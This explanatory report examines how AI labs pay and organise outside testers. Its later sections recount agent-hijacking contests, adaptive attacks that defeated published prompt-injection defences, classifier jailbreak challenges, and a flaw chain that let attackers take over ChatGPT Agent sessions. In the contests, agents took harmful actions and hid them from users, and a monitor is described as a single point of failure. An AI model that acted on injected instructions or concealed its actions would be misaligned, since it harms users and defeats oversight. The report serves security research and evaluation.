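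HackerOne's triagers come from outside the company whose product is being tested, but the process isn't independent, because that company is HackerOne's customer and writes the rules the triagers apply. HackerOne has a team that mediates disputes, which could help a hunter whose valid report was misread. It is less likely to help one who thinks the company set the bounty's scope too narrowly.

### The flood of AI-written reports

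Bounties depend on reports being harder to write than to check, but AI tools have made them easier to write. The best-documented case is cURL, a free data-transfer tool built into most phones, cars and televisions. Its bounty ran on HackerOne under much the same procedure as bounties for AI agents, though cURL is not an agent itself.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded cURL, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to identify real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the number of submissions doubled and the share that were real fell below 5%. The false reports were long, detailed and plausible, so each took time to disprove. When Stenberg asked a question, some submitters pasted it into a chatbot and sent back the answer. Early in 2026 the project received seven reports in 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability.

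Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for careless reports, and moved reporting to GitHub. In February he called the switch to GitHub a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne in *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). By April, false reports were no longer a problem, according to his post *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). About 15–16% of submissions were real vulnerabilities again, and submissions were arriving at roughly double the 2025 rate.

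Better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than cURL's decision to end payments does. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use, and maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. The effects are hard to separate because cURL changed its payments and its platform within a few weeks, just as the tools were improving.

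In a later post on daniel.haxx.se, *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that cURL was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his days on security reports and thought he might soon have to cut his hours. In another post, *ignore the slop*, he wrote that AI tools could now produce a working demonstration of a flaw with "just a prompt or two", although they were still bad at judging whether a bug was a vulnerability. Anthropic and GitHub both require a working demonstration and allow hunters to use AI if they check the results. That rule should catch most invented flaws, but it doesn't reduce the number of real ones, which someone still has to confirm and repair.

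HackerOne has seen similar growth across its customers, according to figures its chief executive, Kara Sprague, gave in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*. Since January 2025, submissions to bounty platforms had grown 2.8 times and valid reports 1.9 times, so the valid share had fallen by about a third. Most of the invalid reports were duplicates, spam, out-of-scope reports, or observations that weren't vulnerabilities. Sprague said she couldn't reliably separate useful AI-written reports from noise, since many good reports now involve AI too.

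Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the third quarter of 2026 was the platform's busiest ever, with 130% more reports than a year earlier, but that the proportion of useful ones was improving. Lee dates the start of AI-driven volume to February 2026 and calls January part of a human-only era. cURL was already receiving AI-generated reports in 2025, so that can't be literally true, but the problem may well have spread to most of the platform in February.

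### Identity checks, automatic closures and limits

Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began requiring bug hunters to prove their identity before they submit to any paid bounty programme. Under HackerOne's *ID Verification* rules, they generally need to be 18 or older, photograph a physical identity document, and renew the check every year. Each person can verify only one account. Unpaid disclosure programmes remain open to everyone.

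In May, Bugcrowd announced a similar identity check for its managed bounties. It had found people using several accounts to get around bans, and others who seemed to be submitting reports to train AI systems on the replies. An identity check makes both harder. But HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose documents its verification partner doesn't support, so some capable hunters can't take part because of where their documents were issued. Labs that want testers from more countries should probably worry about this.

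HackerOne also uses AI agents to close reports that they judge to be clear cases of spam, duplication or irrelevance. Lee says these agents process close to half of all reports and are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple decisions. If a hunter comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it. The software company Elastic built its own triage agent after receiving over 1,390 reports in six months. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the agent agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. At that rate, the agent and a human would disagree on about 200 of those reports, though the human wouldn't always be right.

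Automatic triage looks riskier for reports about agents. An attack that works 60% of the time satisfies OpenAI's rule, but a triage agent that tries it only once has a 40% chance of seeing it fail. A report about prompt injection also normally includes the injection, which is text a stranger wrote to make an AI system misbehave. The triage agent has to read that text, so it needs protection from the kind of attack it is assessing.

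Other measures limit how much each person can send:

- Bugcrowd restricts the number of open reports from accounts with poor records, and may ban an account after ten invalid ones.
- HackerOne has given companies more control over submission thresholds and volume on their public programmes since October.
- Node.js, an open-source project that runs JavaScript programs, now requires a Signal score of at least 1.0, but lets newer researchers send a limited number of reports.
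- Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, makes hunters permanently destroy one unit of the currency SOL for each report they want considered for a bounty, according to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. They lose it even if the report is a duplicate.

These limits penalise careless reporters the most, but they also make it riskier to report a finding when the rules are unclear. GitHub warns that submitting a finding from its ineligible list may damage a hunter's Signal score. Hunters can usually tell from the list whether a conventional flaw qualifies, but with a hijacked agent they may have to guess whether the company will blame its own product, the model or the user. A few wrong guesses could leave a newcomer unable to report to programmes that require a good record.

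## What are outside testers paid, and how does pay shape what they look for?

A lot of testing finds nothing worth reporting, and how a company pays for testing determines whether the tester or the funder bears the cost of that time. For example, a bounty hunter who misreads the scope of a company's program isn't paid for those hours and also loses some reputation.

### Five ways to pay

When a lab pays testers for their time, it bears the risk that they find nothing. OpenAI pays members of its Red Teaming Network for the projects they join, and a contracted firm normally charges for its testers whether or not they break anything. These testers can try attacks that are unlikely to work without losing income. They can also report that a safeguard held, which is useful to know and which a bounty doesn't pay for. But they earn more mostly by getting hired again, so a tester who hopes for more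 work has some reason to be agreeable and little reason to keep looking for flaws once the report looks respectable.

A bug bounty pays only the first person to report each flaw that fits the company's rules, so the tester bears the risk of working for nothing. Someone who spends a month on a browser agent earns nothing if they find no flaws, or if the one real flaw they find was reported by somebody else a day earlier.

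In a prize competition, the organiser knows the total cost in advance. Entrants bear the risk of finding nothing, and their winnings also depend on how well the others do. The organiser awards prizes according to a scoring measure, such as the number of targets broken, which may not reflect how much each attack would hurt users.

An unrestricted grant doesn't depend on finding anything, so the funder bears the risk. Pistorius reported one such grant, $25,000 from Microsoft for Emily Tseng's lab. These grants mainly reward a researcher's earlier work, since the funder has little else to judge by. They suit questions that take a long time to study and that no single bug report would answer. If Microsoft gave the same sum to all 18 labs in its alliance, the total would be $450,000, or about 2% of what it paid in bounties in the year to June 2026.

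A tester can also sell a finding to a third party. Mozilla's 0DIN programme buys flaws in AI models built by other companies. Testers still risk finding nothing to sell, but the model's developer no longer decides which flaws are worth paying for. That could help someone with a jailbreak that OpenAI's public bounty excludes. But the buyer needs a use for the flaw, and would probably prefer one that affects many models to one in a single company's mail connector. Contracts can also rule out a sale. Participants in Anthropic's private bounty may not disclose a jailbreak elsewhere without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

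### What the companies offer

OpenAI announced its safety bounty without giving any sums, but SecurityWeek and Quinn both put the maximum at $7,500. Published figures for its security bounty conflict because OpenAI raised the maximum from $20,000, the figure in an older copy of its rules, to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*.

According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, up to $15,000 for the same kind of attack in a standard product, and up to $15,000 for a leak of sensitive data in either. Bonuses can bring the total to $30,000, according to *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025).

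| Programme | Advertised award | Conditions, or average paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Up to $7,500 | Average of $500 for the first two rewarded flaws | Quinn |
| OpenAI security bounty | Up to $100,000 | Average of $590.95 over three months | Quinn |
| Anthropic public bounty | $100 in two special cases; the rules of May 2026 give no general scale | Pays only the first report of a flaw | Anthropic |
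| Anthropic private jailbreak bounty | Up to $35,000 per new universal jailbreak | Sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are | Anthropic |
| Google AI bounty | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Depends on product and type of harm | McDade |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | $4,000 to $30,000 | More at Microsoft's discretion | Microsoft |

The two special cases in Anthropic's public bounty are reports that lead the company to document a risk and flaws that a third party fixes with Anthropic coordinating. Anthropic also treats new features in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means lower awards when outsiders first see a new agent.

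The top award for a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers has more than doubled since 2024, when it was $15,000, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Anthropic offered $25,000 in 2025. The 2024 round covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cybersecurity, while the current bounty concentrates on biology. Anthropic hasn't given a reason for the increases, but paying more would make sense if these jailbreaks were getting harder to find.

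Within Microsoft's range for Copilot, awards differ widely by type of flaw. Microsoft classes prompt injection as "inference manipulation", changing how a model responds to a request without changing the model itself. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, it lists at most $8,000 for a critical flaw of this type and $4,000 for an important one. Moderate and low-severity flaws earn nothing. An apparently older award table for the consumer version of Copilot offered up to $1,000 for a moderate flaw. If Microsoft rated the hidden deadline email as moderate, a tester who found it in an office mail assistant would earn nothing, even though office workers are the people most likely to miss a contract deadline.

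Pay also depends on the quality of the report. On the same Microsoft 365 table, a critical inference manipulation earns $8,000 with a high-quality report and $2,000 with a low-quality one. Microsoft has since announced that it will assess reports as "Complete" or "Not Complete", which may replace these grades.

### What the companies pay

Advertised maximums are a poor guide to ordinary earnings. OpenAI's average security award was about 1/170 of the maximum. Typical awards were already small in the bounty's first days in 2023, when most were between $200 and $300 and a single payment of $6,500 raised the average to $1,287.50, according to Fortune (2023).

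Microsoft paid over $20 million in the year to June 2026 for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). That averages roughly $7,900 per report and $35,600 per researcher. A year earlier, it paid $17 million to 344 researchers, or about $49,400 each (Microsoft, 2025).

The average payment per researcher fell because the number of paid researchers rose by 63% while total payments rose by only about 18%. Experienced hunters may not have earned less, since many newcomers with one small finding each could have lowered the average by themselves. eSecurity Planet suggests that AI tools helped more people find simpler bugs, which is plausible but hard to check without knowing how the money was distributed.

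It is also unclear how much of the $20 million went to flaws in AI products. Microsoft's live hacking event, Zero Day Quest, paid $2.3 million and drew nearly 700 reports, but it covered both cloud and AI systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*, Microsoft attributed part of the rise in submissions to people using AI to find bugs, but those bugs could be in any product.

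### The average prize in a contest

Two competitions on Gray Swan's arena give an idea of what contest entrants earn. A large agent contest in 2025 offered $171,800, and its almost 2,000 entrants made about 62,000 successful attacks. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000, and its 464 entrants made 8,648 successful attacks.

The average prize per entrant was about $86 in both contests, presumably by coincidence. Per successful attack, the organisers paid $2.77 in the larger contest and $4.63 in the smaller one. Both figures are far below the $500 average in OpenAI's safety bounty, probably partly because many of the successful attacks were variations on one idea, tried against several models. A bounty would have paid for the idea once and closed the rest as duplicates.

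In an open contest, a few entrants usually do most of the work and take most of the money, so hardly anyone earns the average. For example, Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge in 2025 had 339 participants and paid $55,000, an average of $162 each, but the whole sum went to four teams, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, so Anthropic paid about 18 cents per interaction.

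### How many hours is a $25,000 prize worth?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical safety questions. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

If we ignore the smaller awards, the $25,000 prize is a fair substitute for a fixed hourly rate when a tester's expected winnings at least match what they would earn for the same hours. Their chance of winning must therefore be at least (hourly rate × hours) / 25,000.

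| Hours spent | At $50 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 40 | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 250 | 50% | 100% | Never worthwhile |

The hourly rates are assumptions. The table also treats a 4% chance of $25,000 as equal to a guaranteed $1,000, but a tester who needs the money for rent would want better odds.

A weekend's attempt is worthwhile even with a small chance of success, but a serious campaign of several weeks needs a very good one. Competition makes a good chance harder to get, because OpenAI pays the $25,000 only once and the entrants' chances can't add up to more than 100%. At $100 an hour, the prize covers 250 hours of work, which is about six weeks for one person or ten hours each for 25 people.

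Testers have put in far more time than that for less money. In the trial that followed its 2024 call for testers, Anthropic estimated that 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype of its classifiers. That is about 16 hours each, or more than $300,000 of work in total at $100 an hour. The top reward was $15,000, so to average that rate, each participant would have needed about an 11% chance of winning it, or about 20 winners overall. Nobody won it because nobody found a universal jailbreak, according to Jikguard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system*. Anthropic may have paid smaller sums for partial successes.

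The participants must have had other reasons to take part. Some probably enjoyed it, and others may have wanted to build the record of jailbreaks that Anthropic looks for when it admits people to its private bounty. Either way, the lab got a great deal of free labour. Even the failed attempts were useful, since they suggested that the classifiers worked. Under the current terms of its private bounty, Anthropic may keep, use and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further.

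Uncertain pay seems acceptable for hobbyists who know the odds. It is a poor way to get a thorough test, because the people who could earn the most elsewhere have the most reason to stay away, and nobody has to test the dull parts of a system. A lab that needs to know whether its email agent resists hijacking in 12 languages should probably pay by the hour.

### Where the money steers testers

The hijacking that sends a stranger the user's bank statement earns at most $7,500 in OpenAI's safety bounty. If OpenAI blames a connector and moves the report to the security bounty, the maximum is over 13 times as high, even though the user loses the same document.

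The connector flaw arguably deserves a higher reward because it might expose every customer's files at once, whereas the email has to reach each victim. But an attacker can send an email to many people, and the two maximums give hunters a clear reason to study connectors rather than the model's behaviour. The average rewards actually paid, $500 and $590.95, are much closer, although the $500 average comes from only two rewarded flaws. Google avoids most of this problem by paying whichever reward is higher.

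Pay also draws skilled prompt writers towards biology. They can try for $35,000 from Anthropic's private bounty or $7,500 from OpenAI's safety bounty. Labs have a good reason to pay more for a working jailbreak for weapons advice, since it could do far more damage than a leaked bank statement. But the higher pay leaves fewer skilled people to spend their spare time on agent hijacking, which labs' recruiting criteria already tend to neglect.

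The rule against paying for duplicates lowers the expected pay for obvious flaws. If ten hunters find the same $5,000 flaw in the same week, only the first to report it gets paid, so the average is about $500 each. The rule encourages hunters to report quickly, which protects users. But it also encourages them to avoid the most popular features, where many others are looking and an attack might affect the most people.

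Paying only the first winner has a similar effect on jailbreak contests. In its GPT-5 rules, OpenAI didn't promise to pay for a second universal jailbreak, even though one that used a different method might be just as useful to it, since fixing the first could leave the second working. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, which seems better because testers still have a reason to continue after somebody else has won.

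Hunters who feel cheated may also stop cooperating. One hunter, using the name Nightmare Eclipse, published unpatched Microsoft flaws after alleging that the company had mishandled reports and withheld payments, according to eSecurity Planet. Microsoft may have had good reasons not to pay, but companies decide the final amount of nearly every bounty, so a hunter who disagrees has little leverage other than publishing the flaw.

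### Routine bugs are getting cheaper

Bounties reward people for finding bugs that are hard to find, and AI tools have made some bugs much easier to find. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. At its average award of $7,900, Microsoft would have paid outside hunters about $1.8 million for the same 231 bugs.

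Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, told Help Net Security that routine medium-severity bugs will probably earn less. Companies already pay less, or nothing, for low-severity findings and for those a tool can find automatically. Findings that take more judgment may hold or gain value. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of hunters said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Total payments to researchers still rose by 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

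GitHub (2026) has changed its prices in the same direction. Since 27 July, its public bounty has paid $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one. Members of a new invitation-only VIP programme get $1,000, $7,500, $20,000 and at least $30,000 for the same four levels. Researchers qualify for the programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones.

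The gap between the two scales may encourage some hunters to delay reporting critical flaws. A hunter with six low-severity findings who discovers a critical flaw can report it at once for $10,000, or first find one more small bug, qualify for the VIP programme, and then report the critical flaw for three times as much. Waiting risks someone else reporting it first, but might well be worthwhile for a flaw that few people could find. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying the VIP rate for any report that qualifies the hunter for the programme.

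Some companies have stopped paying for certain reports. Google no longer accepts reports of product flaws in its open-source software, after a surge in mostly invalid automated submissions, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Intel suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but it hasn't confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*.

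A bug can be just as dangerous after its price falls. Sprague points out that cheaper discovery helps attackers too, so leaving a medium-severity flaw unfixed could cost a company more than before. About 70% of security leaders told HackerOne that confirmed findings were arriving faster than their teams could handle them. When repairs lag behind findings, it may be better to pay for fixes. Google has pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Outsiders can't fix a closed agent like ChatGPT Agent, because they don't have the code or the model.

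It is hard to say whether agent hijackings will get cheaper as well. Simple hijackings probably will, because software can write and try thousands of hidden instructions. But a tester needs some understanding of office life to see that marking one email as read could lose somebody a contract. This resembles what Sprague calls business logic, where a flaw depends on how an organisation works. She thinks people still have an advantage there. Demand is growing too. The number of HackerOne programmes that cover AI systems doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI flaws rose by 222%.

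### Conditions for invited testers

Companies publish much less about what they pay invited red-teamers. OpenAI's call for applications to its Red Teaming Network gave no rate, and perhaps five hours of work a year would not provide a living. That favours people who already have a salary, such as professors, over independent testers who need steady work.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for these testers to prove their skill to future employers. Participants in Anthropic's private bounty need permission to describe even their own jailbreaks. In a public bounty or contest, a tester can at least build up a visible score.

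Some of the work is also unpleasant. OpenAI looked for experts in child safety, among other fields, for its Network, and testing a safeguard in such a field means asking for disturbing material and sometimes receiving it. Ahmad and colleagues include psychological harm to testers among the risks of red-teaming, since testers must think like attackers and handle harmful content. Testing for agent hijacking is usually less unpleasant, because the material is mostly fake invoices, calendar entries and marketing emails.

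The way a lab pays can make this exposure worse. A tester paid by the hour can stop after a distressing afternoon and still be paid for it. A tester competing for an all-or-nothing prize may read harmful answers for weeks and earn nothing, and stopping early means losing any chance of being paid for the hours already worked.

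## What have outside testers found that inside testing had not?

In two large contests, outsiders hijacked agents built on every model they attacked. Researchers have also broken a dozen published defences, and a government team found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions after OpenAI had released the product. It is tempting to conclude that labs should give outside testing its own process, but that runs together three different claims:

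- Outsiders find flaws.
- Outsiders find flaws that the lab's own staff missed.
- A separate outside process finds more than one that outsiders and staff run together.

Overwhelming evidence shows that outsiders find flaws. A few good cases suggest that they find flaws staff missed, although most of the details come from the companies involved. None of the contests, bounties or government campaigns behind this evidence compared running external testing separately from internal testing with running the two jointly.

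### 1.8 million attacks in a month

Gray Swan ran a contest to attack AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that contestants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models.

In each of the 44 scenarios, an agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and contestants were given a rule to make it break. For example, they might try to make the agent reveal another patient's medical records, or buy a gun for a user despite having information that the user was 14. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. AI systems judged the attempts, and human experts were available for appeals.

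Zou and colleagues calculated success rates by dividing successful attacks by user sessions. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect injections succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2%. These results are a good reason to test agents with poisoned documents as well as hostile users. But contestants chose their own methods, and one category of scenario has no figure for indirect attacks, so some of the gap may come from differences between scenarios rather than the type of attack.

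Contestants eventually made every model fail in every scenario. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded in close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. More capable models were not reliably more secure.

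### Attacks that had to stay hidden

The hidden deadline email comes from a later Gray Swan contest, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Over three weeks, contestants made about 272,000 indirect injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as mail or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

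An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the exact harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final answer kept the attack hidden from the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The concealment rule lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the check in about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. Given its overall rate, it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts. When either model took the harmful action but failed the check, an attentive user would have had some chance of noticing.

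A model can have many weak points even if attacks on it rarely succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If contestants had been running out of weak points to exploit, successes should have become rarer towards the end, although many of the later successes were probably variations on attacks that already worked.

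### Why the two sets of rates aren't comparable

Someone who compared 27.1% in the spring 2025 contest with 8.5% at worst in the concealment contest might think agents had become much safer. The models may well have improved, but the contests measured different things:

| | Spring 2025 contest | Concealment contest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13, mostly newer |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
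| What counted as success | The agent broke its rules | The agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user |
| Successes divided by | User sessions | Individual attempts |
| Reported rates | 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones, averaged over models | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

Counting attempts instead of sessions could by itself account for a large part of the apparent drop in success rate between the spring 2025 contest and the later concealment contest. The spring contest had a success rate of 12.7% per session, but dividing its 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. The equivalent per-attempt figure for the concealment contest is 3.2%. These similar rates don't rule out improvement, because the later contest used different scenarios and a stricter test of success.

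A single model's attack success rate depends heavily on how it is tested. In the concealment contest, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

If those attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a 4.7% chance of success on one attempt would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual figure after 100 was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios withstand many attempts while others can be breached in a few. An attacker who can choose the target will look for the easier ones.

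### What the contest rules gave the attackers

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Contestants had advantages that a criminal sending a fake invoice to a stranger's agent would not have. They could see the conversation and the target action, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally run around their models. Most models also ran without the extended reasoning they can do before answering.

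But the contest was harder than real life in one respect, because contestants had a single turn and couldn't adapt to what the agent did next. The average also includes many failed attempts by inexperienced contestants. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. Someone who copies a proven attack could therefore do far better than 0.5%, at least until the developer blocks it. The contest rates better reflect how hard it was to find a working attack than how often a good one works.

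### Did the labs already know?

Neither paper compares the successful attacks with what the labs' own testers had already found. OpenAI and Anthropic helped with both contests, and their staff may have seen many of the same attacks before. The contests therefore show that outsiders find flaws, but they are much weaker evidence that staff had missed those flaws.

Outside testers did provide a comparison across developers, which a lab can't get by testing only its own agents. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In the organisers' selection, the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that broke weaker models rarely worked on Claude. Anthropic's staff might have discovered some of those 44 attacks by themselves, but somebody had to try them on competitors' models to learn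 that they were an industry-wide problem.

A lab can look for weaknesses that its models share with competitors' models, since it can buy access to them. But a contest host can more easily get several labs to cooperate, and the labs can learn about a shared weakness without one of them announcing that it has been attacking the others' models.

### Defences that passed their designers' tests

There is clearer evidence that people miss flaws in their own work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

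The defences' designers had mostly tested them with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text in a prompt and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Standard attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

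The study also included a contest with over 500 participants. Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence. In the automated search, a language model repeatedly rewrote an attack using feedback on earlier attempts.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 scenarios | 75% |
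| Automated search, up to 800 attempts per scenario | 69% |

The first row overstates people's advantage because it pools the attempts of hundreds of contestants, while the search had one run at each scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke only about two more than the search did, and the other two did worse than the search. An appendix lists a human success rate of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence. This could be rounding, or it could mean that the 100% depends on which scenarios were in the comparison.

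Other people found flaws that the designers had missed, but not necessarily because they were outsiders. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger, better-adapted attacks. They advise designers to try to break their own defences by hand, since designers are often best placed to find the weaknesses. A lab whose internal team tests only against old attacks could get much of the same benefit by having that team design stronger ones.

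CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a similar effect from an earlier government exercise. CAISI and UK AISI together developed new hijacking attacks against an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a simulated office, on tasks the testers hadn't used when designing the new attacks, the best standard attack worked 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The model is long out of date, but the result still shows that an agent that resists familiar attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI measured both figures itself, so the exercise didn't test what Anthropic's own team could have done.

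### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Outside testers sometimes don't find the flaw they are looking for. In a trial of Anthropic's prototype classifiers, testers spent 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that could get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions in detail.

But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was too expensive to use in a product, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it automatically with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The share of prompts that worked fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

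In February 2025, Anthropic put a model with safeguards online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Entrants spent around 3,700 hours trying, according to Anthropic. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

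This doesn't show that an open crowd is better than a selected group, because the two groups attacked different systems with different questions. The difference could also be luck. If testers found a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average, a group working for 3,000 hours would still have a 44% chance of finding none.

The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets through every question. The automated test could not have shown that one existed, because its 4.4% success rate is an average over separate prompts. Anthropic had said beforehand that its classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, but it took outsiders to find one that worked.

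The conditions again favoured the attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live product, staff could update them when a new method appeared and investigate users who kept setting them off.

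### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the best evidence that outsiders find agent flaws that staff missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities that CAISI found in July 2025, after the product's release. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into.

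CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections, but then found that hijacking the agent could get around those protections. The full chain of attacks worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

OpenAI credits the CAISI team's mix of skills for the discovery. A specialist in conventional security might have found the two software flaws but dismissed them as harmless, while someone who only wrote prompt injections would probably not have found them. The mix of skills explains the discovery better than independence does, because other outsiders also missed the flaws when they tested ChatGPT Agent before launch. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on it and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat.

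FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards' design relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure if someone compromised the monitor. Such a warning is hard to reward through a bug bounty because there is no working attack to demonstrate, but it may be more useful to the developer than another successful attack prompt.

Nearly all the public detail about CAISI's discovery comes from OpenAI. CAISI (2025) confirmed that it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic identify security issues but referred readers to the companies' posts for specifics, as did UK AISI. The reported repair time comes only from OpenAI. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial belief that the flaws were useless to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account, which is less embarrassing for the company, attributes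 it to CAISI.

CyberScoop also inferred that OpenAI might be exploring a separate red-teaming process for agents, because it already had selected red-teamers. OpenAI itself described a collaboration in which CAISI had early access and reported its findings directly to the company. If anything, the case supports working together, although nobody knows what CAISI would have found without help.

### Government testers with inside information

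UK AISI worked even more closely with OpenAI. From May to August 2025, it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI received unreleased versions of the safeguards and could read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep trying attacks.

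The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes and others to extra training for the classifiers. In one group of flaws, faulty configuration let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI's staff could in principle have found these flaws by checking their own settings, but they hadn't.

OpenAI admits that this access helped UK AISI find some failures that real attackers would have had much more trouble reaching, so the number of reports doesn't measure how exposed users were. It does suggest that testers with inside information can find a lot in a few months.

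Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar access to its classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists weaknesses to prompt injection, encoded requests and other ways of disguising harmful content. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

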